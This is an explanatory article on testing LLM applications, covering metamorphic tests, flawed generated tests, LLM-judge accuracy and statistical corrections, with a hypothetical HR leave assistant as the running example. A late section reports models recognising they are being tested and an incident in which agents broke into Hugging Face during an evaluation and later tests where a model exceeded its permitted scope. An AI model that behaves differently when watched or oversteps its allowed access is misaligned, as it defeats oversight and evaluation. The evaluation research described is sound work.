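### From 191 relations to 561,267 tests

The study began with a literature search of 1,024 papers, 44 of which stated metamorphic relations for language software. Those 44 papers contained 191 different relations for 24 tasks. The researchers implemented 36 of the relations and applied them to four tasks: answering questions from a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, scoring sentiment, and naming the relation between two things in a text.

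They drew 1,000 inputs from a standard dataset for each task. Ordinary code made the simple edits, such as swapping characters, and an LLM made harder ones, such as paraphrasing. They then ran the original and edited inputs through three models that are now old: GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the 561,267 tests failed. By model, the failure rate ranged from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2, and by task, from 12% for question answering to 32% for naming relations. It varied much more between metamorphic relations, from almost 0% to 80%.

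The researchers audited three randomly chosen failures from each combination of model, task and metamorphic relation, dividing the failures among themselves. They judged 62% to be real faults.

The paper gives the number of inspected failures as 937 in its introduction and 967 in its account of the audit. Taking three failures from each of three models for each of the experiment's 108 pairings of task and relation would give at most 972, and slightly fewer if some combinations had under three failures. Both figures fit, but 967 is more likely to be right because it appears with the sampling method and the result. The difference hardly matters, since the margin of error on the 62% is about three percentage points either way.

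The sampling method matters more, because a relation that failed a dozen times counts as much in the 62% as one that failed thousands of times. The figure is therefore an average over combinations, not the share of all reported failures that were real. Multiplying 18% by 62% gives a rough estimate that 11% of the tests exposed a real fault. The researchers inspected no tests that passed, so the audit does not measure how many faults the tests missed.

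Cho and colleagues consider their false-alarm rate comparable to those in earlier work on language software. That comparison is generous, because in 11 of the 15 earlier studies they list, even the highest reported rate was below 38%.

### What caused the false alarms

The most common cause was an edit that changed the input too much or too little. The misspelling "apitpul" for "capital" changed it too much. An edit changes too little when the relation requires a different answer but the right answer stays the same. For example, a program might delete "annual" from "How many days of annual leave can I carry over?" and wrongly require a new number. The relation that removes keywords failed in 39% of tests, and those that add a negation or substitute an antonym failed in 27%, compared with a median of 15% for all 36 relations. Edits that change too little probably caused some of these extra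 failures.

Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. In question answering, 31% arose because two replies that both meant "unknown" were scored as different. A leave assistant would cause the same problem if it replied "The handbook does not cover that" to one wording of a question and "Please ask HR" to another. In naming relations, 24% arose because several answers were right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. The task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another had no false alarms of this kind, because it has only three possible outputs, which code can compare exactly. Developers can get the same benefit by extracting the number or the yes/no answer from each reply before comparing them.

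Rerunning a failed test does not show whether the failure is real. Among the inspected cases, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed in all ten runs. False alarms from faulty edits were the most persistent, with 46% failing every time, because rerunning a test does not correct a faulty question. Those from faulty comparisons often disappeared when the model worded its reply differently. A tester who sees the same failure in every run should therefore recheck the question before concluding that the assistant made a mistake.

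### The most useful relations

Cho and colleagues single out four relations, either for combining many failures with few false alarms or for working well on several tasks.

| Change to the input | Expected effect | Tasks | Failure rate | Most failures inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert words | Same output | 4 | 17% | 36 |
| Change the capitalisation | Same output | 4 | 10% | 36 |
| Put nouns and adjectives in capitals | Stronger sentiment | 1 | 21% | 9 |
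| Swap the two sides of a one-way relation, such as parent and child | Opposite relation | 1 | 80% | 9 |

The evidence for the last two is limited. Even if all nine inspected failures were real, the overall share of real failures could be as low as 66%. Inserting words and changing capitals have better support and suit almost any application. The leave assistant should give the same number for "How many days can I carry over?", "How many days can I actually carry over?" and the same question in capitals.

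In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) describe the open-source tool they built for this experiment. A developer supplies questions without answers, a task prompt and a choice of relations, and the tool lists the pairs of replies that break a relation.

In one example, GPT-4o received a passage stating that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque. It was asked which features glaciers form and correctly replied "unknown", because the passage gives only the place where glaciers form. When the tool added random spaces, GPT-4o replied "cirque", and the tool flagged the pair.

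False-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. A developer should therefore inspect some failures for each relation on their own application and drop the relations that produce mostly false alarms.

### Faulty questions and wrong answers

The tests in that study started from questions that people had already checked. When an LLM writes the whole test, the question and its reference answer can also be wrong. Bhagat and colleagues, whose method turns written scenarios into conversations, asked people to rate some of these conversations before the method's usual human check. The raters also rated conversations from the human-written datasets QuAC and HybriDialogue.

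| Rating | Celebrities, generated | Celebrities, human-written | Sport, generated | Sport, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81% | 87% | 84% | 90% |
| Answerable | 84% | 64% | 74% | 95% |
| Coherent | 70% | 90% | 60% | 87% |

The raters also found that 90% of the generated conversations matched their scenario. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that the generated conversations are comparable to human-written ones. That is a fair conclusion for correctness, where the gap is about six points, but not for coherence, where it is 20 points or more. Human-written tests have errors too, so a company's older, hand-made cases may also need checking.

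If 16% to 19% of the reference answers are wrong, an assistant that always answered correctly would fail that share of the tests. The later human check covers only whether a question is answerable and fits the scenario, so it could pass a question whose reference answer is wrong.

Some generators use automatic filters to remove bad questions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAGRouter-Bench*, kept only 3,414 of 7,444 generated questions, or 45.9%. Their filter had three parts:

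- An LLM answered from the supporting passages, and the filter rejected the question if this answer did not match the reference.
- For questions meant to need several documents, it rejected any that a single document could answer.
- It rejected questions that gave away their own answer or that an LLM could answer from memory.

Only the first of these mainly checks for mistakes. The others reject valid questions that are unsuitable for comparing retrieval methods. The share of questions kept therefore depended heavily on their type. The filter kept between 21% and 42% of the questions meant to need two or three documents, depending on the collection, and 92% of the single-passage questions about novels and legal documents.

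The higher figure is more relevant to a leave assistant, because most employees' questions need one passage and no public model has memorised the company's handbook. A company could also keep many of the questions that Wang and colleagues would reject. For example, a question about notice periods is still a good test if it turns out to need one page instead of two.

Two people checked 200 questions and agreed with the filter on 94%. They agreed with each other on 91%, so the filter was about as reliable as a person on this task. A company that uses such a filter should check some of the rejected questions as well as the accepted ones, because a filter that discards every difficult question would leave a suite of valid but easy questions.

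### What a reference answer leaves out

Suppose the leave assistant must list the kinds of leave that do not need a manager's approval. An LLM has written the reference answer "sick leave and bereavement leave", but the handbook also exempts jury service. The assistant would fail if it correctly listed all three. A reviewer could easily approve the reference answer, because both items in it are right.

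Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured how often LLMs make and overlook this kind of mistake. In one experiment, models received 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". They either listed every word that fitted the rule or judged the words one at a time. Without step-by-step reasoning, the largest open model (72 billion parameters) had an F1 of 0.77 when judging and 0.48 when listing. Allowing GPT-5.1 to reason almost removed its gap between judging and listing on this task.

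In another experiment, Chen and colleagues tested LLMs as reviewers of synonym lists from a dictionary database, after planting two wrong words in some lists and removing two correct words from others. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The 72-billion-parameter model restored 38%, but it also added more than five words on average to lists that were already complete.

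On the word lists with exact rules, GPT-5.1 had higher raw scores, catching 94% of the planted wrong entries and restoring 64% of the missing words. But it also proposed additions to 54% of the lists that had nothing missing. After subtracting false alarms, its success rate was 30 percentage points for wrong entries but only nine for missing words, and the true figure for missing words might be zero.

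All these reviewers were models, so the percentages do not apply to people, but the reason for the difference does. A reviewer can check a wrong item by looking it up, but has to think of a missing item before finding it. When the answer is a list, a human reviewer should therefore write their own list from the handbook before looking at the LLM's.

Chen and colleagues also report data from a school assessment product, where a commercial evaluator attributed 316 failures to missing answers and 33 to wrongly included ones. The imbalance fits the experiments, but the evaluator repeated its "fail" verdicts on such items only 25% of the time, so the ratio of roughly ten to one is unreliable.

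The same problem affects generated tests of computer programs, which often reject correct solutions. Suites written by four Qwen models accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs, mostly because the models got the expected outputs wrong. In a smaller comparison, turning on reasoning raised the share accepted by Claude Opus 4.8's suites from 49% to 79%, but did not improve GPT-5.1's.

A developer who already has a correct solution can run it through each generated suite and discard the suites that reject it. Chen and colleagues did this, and for the Qwen suites it cut the rate at which other correct programs were wrongly rejected from between 58% and 81% to 5% or less, though only 20% to 39% of the suites passed the check. Replacing the wrong expected outputs with the correct program's outputs saved many of the rest.

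Similarly, HR can write a correct reply for the leave assistant in its own words, and the tester can run it through the oracle. If the reply fails, the fault is in the test. The tester should also run a clearly wrong reply, since an oracle that accepts everything would pass the first check. Where HR has a verified table of entitlements, code can insert the expected number, so no LLM has to work it out.

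### How closely judges agree with people

An LLM judge can give the wrong verdict even when the question is good and the reference answer is complete. Three of the projects that generate tests from specifications compared their LLM judges with people, each using a different measure.

| Project | Measure | LLM judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| ASSERT | Percentage of verdicts that agree | 80–90%, against about 90% between people |
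| Bloom | Spearman correlation of scores, 40 conversations | 0.86 |
| Bhagat and colleagues | Pearson correlation of verdicts | 0.50–0.70 |

These figures do not show which judge is best, because percentage agreement depends on how common failures are. If 10% of replies are failures, a judge that passes every reply agrees with people 90% of the time. The rate at which people agree with each other gives some context. If two people agree on 90% of pass/fail verdicts, and each makes independent errors at the same rate, each is correct about 95% of the time. Under the same assumptions, ASSERT's judge is correct about 84% to 95% of the time.

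*Spearman correlation* measures whether two graders put the conversations in the same order. It would be 1 even if the judge scored every conversation one point higher than a person did. But Bloom counts a conversation as showing the behaviour when it scores 7 or more, so the extra point would turn every 6 into a positive result. A high Spearman correlation therefore supports Bloom's rankings better than its rates. With 40 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.86 is about 0.75 to 0.93.

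*Pearson correlation* measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. For pass/fail verdicts, it is higher when the judge and the person fail the same replies. It does not show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. The next table shows three imaginary judges, each grading the same 100 replies, of which 20 are real failures.

| Judge | Real failures caught | False alarms | Agreement | Pearson correlation | Failure rate reported |
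|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | Undefined | 0% |
| Strict | 20 | 20 | 80% | 0.61 | 40% |
| Erratic | 10 | 10 | 80% | 0.38 | 20% |

All three judges agree with people on 80% of replies. The strict judge has the highest correlation with people's verdicts but reports twice the true failure rate. The erratic judge reports the correct rate, but half of the failures it reports are false alarms and it misses half of the real ones. A developer would prefer the strict judge for finding and fixing faults, but the erratic one for measuring only the failure rate.

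Bhagat and colleagues describe their LLM judges as strongly reliable because the correlations are statistically significant. But significance shows only that a correlation is above zero, which is a low standard for a judge. The correlations were lower on generated conversations than on human-written ones. For the sports assistant, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation was 0.70 on generated conversations and 0.78 on HybriDialogue, while GPT-4o's was 0.54 on generated conversations and 0.76 on HybriDialogue. A judge that did well on an established dataset may therefore do worse on a company's generated tests.

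### One scenario with two failure rates

The failure rates suggest that the judge was too strict. On questions about celebrities' influence on politics, the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed 54.8% of the answers from an assistant that used GPT-4o and could search repeatedly, while people failed 35.0% of that assistant's answers.

Both samples should contain 70 questions in ten conversations, but they probably do not contain exactly the same answers. If each figure is a simple share of at most 70 answers, 35.0% is possible only with 20, 40 or 60 answers, and 54.8% only with 31, 42 or 62. Part of the 20-point gap could therefore come from answers that are in only one of the samples.

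Different samples are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the judge was stricter than people in all four scenarios that both graded. On average, it failed 55% of answers and people failed 32%. If the samples were the same and the judge's correlation of 0.61 for the celebrity assistant applied to them, the judge would have caught almost all the failures that people found. It would also have failed about 34% of the answers that people accepted, so even an assistant with no faults would get a failure rate of about 34%.

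For the sports assistant, the judge's average rate was only about 8 to 10 points above people's, depending on which version of the assistant is compared. The same judge can therefore be much stricter on one application than on another. Newer models may make better judges, but a company would still need to measure its judge on its own application.

### Correcting the failure rate

If a company knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the failure rate. *Sensitivity*, Se, is the share of real failures that the judge fails. *Specificity*, Sp, is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, the judge reports

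q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

The first term is the real failures it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, a reported rate of 20% implies a true rate of (0.2 − 0.1)/0.8, or 12.5%.

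The numbers are easier to follow with a suite of 800 cases:

| | Judge fails | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable replies | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 160 | 640 | 800 |

The judge is right 90% of the time, yet 70 of the 160 failures it reports, or 44%, are false alarms. Acceptable replies outnumber real failures seven to one, so even a small error rate on acceptable replies produces many false alarms. As the assistant improves, a larger share of reported failures are false alarms, even if the judge stays the same.

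The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The people who measured the judge's errors gave the right verdicts.
- Sensitivity and specificity are the same in the new run as in the cases used to measure them. A new version of the assistant that writes longer replies could break this assumption, and so could a suite with more difficult topics.
- Sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. Otherwise the judge is no better than chance.

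If the formula gives a negative rate, the judge reported fewer failures than would be expected from false alarms alone, given its measured specificity. The true rate may be close to zero, or the measured specificity may be too low.

Measuring sensitivity and specificity precisely takes many labelled cases. If the company measured them on 50 real failures and 50 acceptable replies, the corrected failure rate of 12.5% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because a small error in it affects all 700 acceptable replies.

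### How many verdicts to check, and which ones first

It usually takes fewer checks to correct the current run directly. People check a random sample of the cases that the judge failed and another of those it passed. If they confirm a share c of the reported failures and find that a share m of the passes should have failed, the corrected rate is

q × c + (1 − q) × m

In the 800-case example, c is 90/160 and m is 10/640, which again gives 12.5%. With 50 checks in each group, the margin is roughly four points instead of ten. But people have to check new samples after every run, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula lets them reuse earlier measurements as long as the judge's error rates have not changed.

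The right sample size depends on how precise the company needs to be.

| Cases checked in a group | Margin on c, if about 60% of reported failures are real | 95% upper limit on m, if the sample contains no missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | 5.8% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 3.0% |
| 200 | ±7 points | 1.5% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 0.7% |

A company with 200 test cases and 40 reported failures should read at least 50 of the passes and all 40 failures, which it has to diagnose anyway. At two minutes each, these 90 cases take three hours. For a suite of several thousand, 100 failures and 100 passes are a reasonable start, with more for any property that affects the decision to release. Two people should grade some of the same cases independently. If they often disagree, the company should revise the specification before attributing errors to the judge.

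Random samples are right for estimating rates, but a company also wants to find the worst errors quickly. It should first check every reported failure that could seriously harm someone, such as revealing a colleague's sick leave, and a larger share of the passes on the same property, because a missed failure there does more harm than a false alarm.

The next cases to check are those most likely to be faulty tests. These include cases that fail in every run, cases with relations that require the answer to change, and cases whose reference answers are lists. They also include cases that every version of the assistant fails, since a wrong reference answer would make them all fail.

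Cho and colleagues suggest using the similarity score to decide which failures to inspect. If two replies should match and the threshold is 0.8, a pair that scores 0.78 may well be a false alarm, while one that scores 0.2 is more likely to be a real contradiction. A developer looking for faults in the assistant should therefore start with the lowest scores, and one who wants to improve the oracle should start with those near the threshold.

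The company should record these hand-picked cases separately from the random samples and leave them out of c and m.

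## Evidence from real users and working teams

Even when a test has a sound question, a correct reference answer and a reliable judge, the question may be one no user would ask. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) measured how much generated questions differ from real ones for MiNIonek, a chatbot that answers students' questions about timetables, scholarships and procedures at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology.

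### Generated and real questions for one chatbot

The generated set has 1,851 questions, which Google's Gemini Notebook produced at its default settings from the faculty's web pages and PDFs. The chatbot had no users yet, so Kucia and Gawlik surveyed students about what they had recently needed to know. After removing duplicates, they had 322 questions from 89 people. Two people who had helped to assemble the documents then labelled the questions by topic and, where possible, by the page that held the answer.

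The generated questions are full sentences on topics such as the conditions for registering for the next semester, while the students wrote things like "Session end date?" and "Timetable?"

| | Generated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Different pages needed | 165 | 53 |
| Share that needed one of the top three pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Questions about class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
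| Questions about theses | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| Questions with no single source page | 0% | 49% |

The last row matters most for abstention. If 49% of questions were unanswerable, Claude Sonnet 4, the more cautious model in the LIT-RAGBench comparison, would be a better choice than o4-mini, even if a needless refusal were as bad as an invented answer.

But 49% probably overestimates the share of unanswerable questions. The 157 questions in this group include some that needed live data or facts about the student, and some that were too ambiguous to match to a page. An application with the right tools could look up many of the missing facts, as the leave assistant does with a leave balance, and it could resolve many of the ambiguous questions by asking for clarification. Students may also be more likely to remember questions that the website didn't answer than ones it answered at once. Even so,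 a suite in which every question has a source page would test none of these situations.

### A slower retriever with no benefit

Kucia and Gawlik then tested three retrievers on all the generated questions and on the 165 real questions that had a source page. All three used the same embedding model. Two searched by meaning alone, in different databases, and the third also matched words.

| Retriever | Hit@5, generated | Hit@5, real | Time per question |
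|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning only, ChromaDB | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 s |
| Meaning only, Qdrant | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 s |
| Meaning and words, Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 s |

A developer with only the generated questions would have chosen the third retriever, which took eight times as long as the first but had no advantage on real questions. Long generated questions contain many words that a word-matching search can use, while a real question like "Timetable?" contains only one, which may appear on dozens of pages.

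Kucia and Gawlik describe this as a reversal of the ranking, but 52.7% and 54.5% of 165 questions are 87 and 90, and a difference of three questions is safer to call a tie. The first and third retrievers also have identical scores on real questions on all five of the paper's measures, which is odd for two different systems and a reason not to rely on the exact values. Even with a tie, the third retriever is a poor choice because it is slower. Most of the extra time comes from the change of database, since adding word matching within Qdrant made the search take only 1.7 times as long.

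The low scores on real questions are harder to interpret than they look, because so many students wanted the same few pages. Kucia and Gawlik calculated the Hit@5 of a program that ignores the question and always returns the five most requested pages. It would score 54.5%, as much as the best retriever. Their figures for the most popular pages allow the same comparison for shorter lists:

| Pages returned | Most requested pages, whatever the question | The three retrievers |
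|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.3% | 31.5–32.1% |
| 3 | 44.4% | 46.1–49.7% |
| 5 | 54.5% | 52.7–54.5% |

The retrievers are somewhat better at putting the right page first, and they can find rare pages that the fixed list never contains. The fixed list also has an unfair advantage, because nobody knows which pages are most popular until the questions arrive. Still, this comparison shows that developers learn little from a single Hit@5 score when demand is concentrated. They could report Hit@5 separately for popular and rare pages, so that a retriever cannot score well by finding only popular pages such as the academic calendar.

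### Why more generated questions did not close the gap

The generated set is eleven times as large as the set of 165 real questions, so Kucia and Gawlik checked whether size could explain the difference. They drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions and scored the third retriever on each one. Its Hit@5 averaged 89.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, and never fell below 82.4%. On the real questions, the same retriever scored 52.7%.

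A larger set of generated questions reduces only the random part of the error. With 165 questions, the score is typically within a few points of what the retriever would get on an unlimited number of questions from the same generator. With 1,851, the standard deviation falls to about 0.7 points. The other part of the error, 37 points here, comes from the difference between the generated questions and the ones students ask.

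A larger set also didn't add many new kinds of question. The full set covers 17 topics, and a sample of 165 questions covered 93% of them on average. Adding more questions mainly increased the number of documents covered, while students' questions were confined to 53 pages.

Changing the mix of topics would not be enough either. In six of the seven largest topics that the sets share, retrieval was worse on the real questions than on the generated ones, so the wording must matter as well. The exception was class schedules, where students' simple keywords matched the main schedule page and the generated questions were needlessly complicated.

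Some document-based generators, such as DataMorgana, let developers set the style of question and how often each type occurs. Kucia and Gawlik used a tool at its default settings, so they have not shown that a well-configured generator would leave the same gap. But the right settings depend on what users ask, so developers have to guess them unless they have collected some real questions whose length and mix of topics they can copy.

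The study has other limits. It covers one faculty, and its real questions come from a survey, where people may write less than they would when asking a chatbot for help. The 89 students contributed more than three questions each on average, so the questions are not independent. Only one person labelled each question, and if a second page also held the answer, retrieving it did not count as correct. Above all, Kucia and Gawlik measured retrieval but did not score the chatbot's answers, so the study does not show how it handled the 157 questions without a source page.

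They recommend collecting 50 to 100 questions from intended users before release. That is enough to detect a difference as large as the one in Warsaw. If half of the questions have no source page, a random sample of 50 has a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points, and a sample of 100 has about ±10. A company could ask its HR department for the last 100 emails about leave, remove the names, and get a rough answer in an afternoon. Emails tend to be longer than chatbot questions, though, so they would be a better guide to topics than to wording.

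### Whether a model behaves the same when tested

Realistic questions also matter because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Most of the evidence for this comes from safety tests of models rather than from question-answering applications. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (October 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, most often when the scenario was strange.

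Anthropic has tried to make such scenarios more realistic in Petri, an open-source tool that, like Bloom, has one LLM act as the user and others judge the conversation. *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes. First, an LLM instructed to look for implausible behaviour checks each message before it reaches the target model and triggers a rewrite if necessary. Second, people revised the scenario instructions by adding specific names and places, removing claims that nobody was watching, and moving the opportunity for misconduct to a later, less obvious point in the conversation.

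Anthropic tried the changes on ten models. On Claude models, the rewritten scenarios alone reduced how often the model mentioned being tested by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so with both changes, a model that had mentioned being tested in 20% of conversations would still do so in about 10.5%.

A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic expects more realism to reduce this too, but has no concrete evidence of how much. Some clues cannot be removed without ruining the test. For example, a scenario that checks whether a model misuses confidential records has to give the model access to such records.

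Most of the models misbehaved about as often after the changes as before. This could mean that recognising a test had little effect on their behaviour, or that they still recognised enough of the tests to behave well in them. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Several models did take fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for, but when Anthropic's researchers read the conversations, they found that some models had not noticed the better-hidden opportunities to take them. Making a test more realistic can therefore weaken it, and its pass rate can rise even if the model has not improved.

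The models in that experiment are now about a year old, but the problem persists. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports increased signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knows when it is being evaluated. OpenAI had already warned in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the previous model, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also advised readers to consider the findings on test recognition alongside the results.

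For most of the leave assistant's tests, this is a small worry. "How many days can I carry over?" looks the same in a test as in use, and the model has no obvious reason to answer it differently. The risk is greater for tests of policy and tool use. A request from "Test User 1" for the chief executive's medical records is easy to recognise as a test, and a refusal shows little about how the assistant would treat a plausible request from a manager. A developer can check for this by running some real questions, with the names changed, alongside generated ones that test the same property. If the assistant fails the real ones more often, the generated ones are too easy or too obviously tests, and the developer can fix them without knowing which.

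### How student teams tested their applications

Most methods in the experiments so far assume that somebody maintains a test suite. *Testing the Untestable?* describes 21 teams of undergraduates who built applications around an LLM for a software course. The applications included meal planners, quiz generators and a digital wardrobe. Each team had to put its application online, and 99 students wrote individual reports on how they had tested their team's application.

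The researchers rank the methods by how often students reported them but give no percentages:

1. Exploratory testing by hand, with a goal such as finding inputs that confuse the model
2. Ad hoc testing by hand, with no plan and usually no record
3. Scripted testing by hand, from a list of cases written in advance
4. Automated tests of single functions
5. Automated tests of several components together

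Most teams combined several of these. The order fits how hard it is to write an oracle. A person can see that a recipe includes an ingredient missing from the photograph, but someone has to define that failure before code can check for it. When students automated checks on the model's output, they often tested its structure and left people to judge its content.

The two most common methods leave little that anyone can rerun. One student complained that it was hard for a teammate to recreate a bug in the model's responses. If someone tries twenty questions on the leave assistant, sees good answers and closes the window, the next change to the prompt could break any of those answers without anyone noticing. Saving the questions, each with a line on what a good answer contains, would take a few minutes and start a test suite.

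Many of the faults were in ordinary code. One application crashed when its database rejected a duplicate entry, and others could not parse replies in an unexpected format. The model's answer might have been fine in such cases, but the user never saw it. This supports testing the whole application as well as the model.

These were students whose course taught and graded exploratory and scripted testing, so professional teams may work differently. The reports also do not show which method found the most faults. They are useful as a description of how people test when they have a deadline and no established process.

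### What companies in Singapore tested

IMDA based its Starter Kit on more professional experience, including a pilot in which over 30 companies tested real applications, and a consultation with more than 60. It concentrates on five risks. For each one, it recommends output tests and component tests. Applied to the leave assistant, they might look like this:

| Risk | Test of the output | Component to check |
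|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Questions the handbook answers, and some outside its scope | Retrieval and the use of the passages |
| Bias in decisions | The same leave request from employees who differ in one respect | The model and its instructions |
| Undesirable content | Requests for insulting or illegal text | Filters on inputs and outputs |
| Data leakage | Attempts to obtain a colleague's records | The standing instructions |
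| Adversarial prompts | Messages or documents that tell the assistant to ignore its rules | The input filter |

For undesirable content and data leakage, IMDA also wants testers to check for over-refusal.

In the case studies, companies chose among these risks. CREX, a start-up whose platform reports hotels' carbon emissions, began by listing how customers used the platform. Its main concern was wrong figures, followed by manipulation (someone might try to get a report of zero emissions) and leaks of company data. Changi Airport had an outside firm, Prism Eval, test its traveller chatbot. Prism Eval's tool rewrote its attacks based on the chatbot's replies, much as a search-based generator does, and covered six categories, including misinformation and illegal activities.

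Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% of the replies to be safe. An application could therefore pass with 80 unsafe replies, which is acceptable only if none of them is serious. A single failure involving dangerous specialised advice, or anything that could mislead citizens, requires an investigation whatever the overall score.

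One of IMDA's figures on sample size needs correcting. A footnote, which refers to the report on the pilot, states that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts for each risk. If the true rate is 0.01%, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 random prompts is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts, more than the footnote suggests, so IMDA is right that brute force is impractical for very rare failures.

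These accounts describe how organisations chose, ran and interpreted their tests. They do not compare the failures found in testing with those users later encountered, so they are better evidence that companies find this kind of testing feasible than that it prevents harm.

### Adding cases from incidents

A suite becomes outdated as the application, its documents and its users change. Real failures are a good source of new cases because they are known to be possible. Anthropic lists real incidents among its best sources of ideas for Petri's scenarios. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company then used the incident to build a new test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without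 the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

A drop from 48% to 0% is impressive, but a developer who knows about an incident can fix that particular failure and leave similar ones in place. The same thing can happen on a smaller scale. Suppose an employee reports that the leave assistant refused her bereavement leave for a grandparent, although the handbook allows it. The developer could turn the report into tests as follows:

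1. Save the question, the retrieved passages, the reply and the version of the application, and remove personal details.
2. Ask HR for the correct answer, in case the employee was mistaken.
3. Run the question several times on the same version to see how often it fails.
4. Write a few variants, such as a step-parent, a shorter wording and a relative whom the handbook excludes.
5. Fix the fault while looking at only some of the variants, and use the others to check the fix.

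The tests include a relative who doesn't qualify because a hasty fix might make the assistant grant bereavement leave to everyone. Holding back some of the variants from the developer shows whether the fix works for the rule in general or only for the original example.

Complaints are a biased source, however. An employee wrongly refused leave has a reason to write to HR, while one wrongly promised extra days may not discover the mistake for months. A developer should also read a random sample of ordinary conversations, if the company's privacy rules allow it.

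### Retiring cases that every model passes

Cases that always pass take time and money to run and make a report longer. Anthropic filters out draft scenarios that seem redundant, unclear or unlikely to be informative, and sometimes tries them on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. Testing on older models is useful because a case may always pass either because newer models have learned to handle the situation or because the case can't reveal a failure. If an older model fails the case, it can reveal at least some failures.

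A developer can do the same with a deliberately damaged version of the application, for example by removing the privacy rule from the leave assistant's instructions. If the assistant still passes the test about colleagues' sick leave, the test may be too weak, or another safeguard may be protecting the information.

A working test case that every current model passes can still catch a later mistake in the application. A company should therefore keep its severe cases and could run the minor ones only before major releases.

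Retiring cases also changes the failure rate. Suppose 20 of 200 cases fail, a rate of 10%. If the developer retires 100 cases that always pass, the rate rises to 20%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. To track progress over time, the company needs to keep a fixed core of cases and measure its failure rate separately from the rest of the suite.

### Rerunning after a change

IMDA recommends repeating the original tests after a significant change to the model, instructions, architecture or features. A smaller selection is enough for scheduled reviews. User feedback may require new cases instead, because it can reveal subjects the suite never covered.

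Some changes come from the model's supplier. As of 18 November 2026, OpenAI planned to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December, six months after announcing the shutdown. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were due to follow on 14 January 2027 with three months' notice, although OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models is six. The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by November it listed GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that had already tested the first replacement might want to test again. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching.

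Pass and fail totals alone are a poor way to compare two versions. Suppose that out of 200 cases, eight that used to pass now fail, and three that used to fail now pass. The failure rate has risen by 2.5 percentage points, but a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur about 23% of the time if the two versions were equally good. The developer should rerun those 11 cases several times on both versions and read the replies before deciding.

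The LLM judge may also be due for retirement, and replacing it can look like a change in the application. To avoid this confusion, the company can save the old version's replies and have the new judge grade them too. The failure rates might be:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Saved replies from the old version | 10% | 16% |
| Replies from the new version | – | 14% |

With the same judge both times, the rate fell from 16% to 14%. Someone who compared the last official result, 10%, with the new 14% would conclude that the assistant had become worse, but those two figures came from different judges. The company would still need people to check some verdicts to find out which judge is more accurate.

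### Keeping a suite portable

The software that stores and runs the tests can disappear as well. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced the end of Evals, a platform where developers kept test data, ran evaluations and viewed the results. Existing evaluations would become read-only on 31 October, and the dashboard and API would shut down on 30 November. OpenAI set the same final date for the reusable prompts that developers stored on its platform, so a team that kept both its prompts and its tests there had to move both by then.

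In a migration guide, OpenAI (2026) recommends Promptfoo, an open-source tool that reads prompts, test cases and pass criteria from a configuration file. Developers can keep this file with the application's code and run the tests on their own computers or automatically after each change. OpenAI explains how to recreate an evaluation by hand, which becomes tedious as the number of cases grows. It also warns that similarity scores may differ between the old system and Promptfoo, and advises developers to validate any recreated grader, especially an LLM judge, before using it to detect regressions.

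A company can make it easier to move to a new tool by keeping its own copy of everything in plain files. For each case, the file needs the question, the acceptable behaviour, the passage that supports it, the property, the severity, and where the case came from. The files should also include the judge's instructions and some saved replies with the verdicts that people gave them. After the move, the developer can grade those replies again and see which verdicts have changed.
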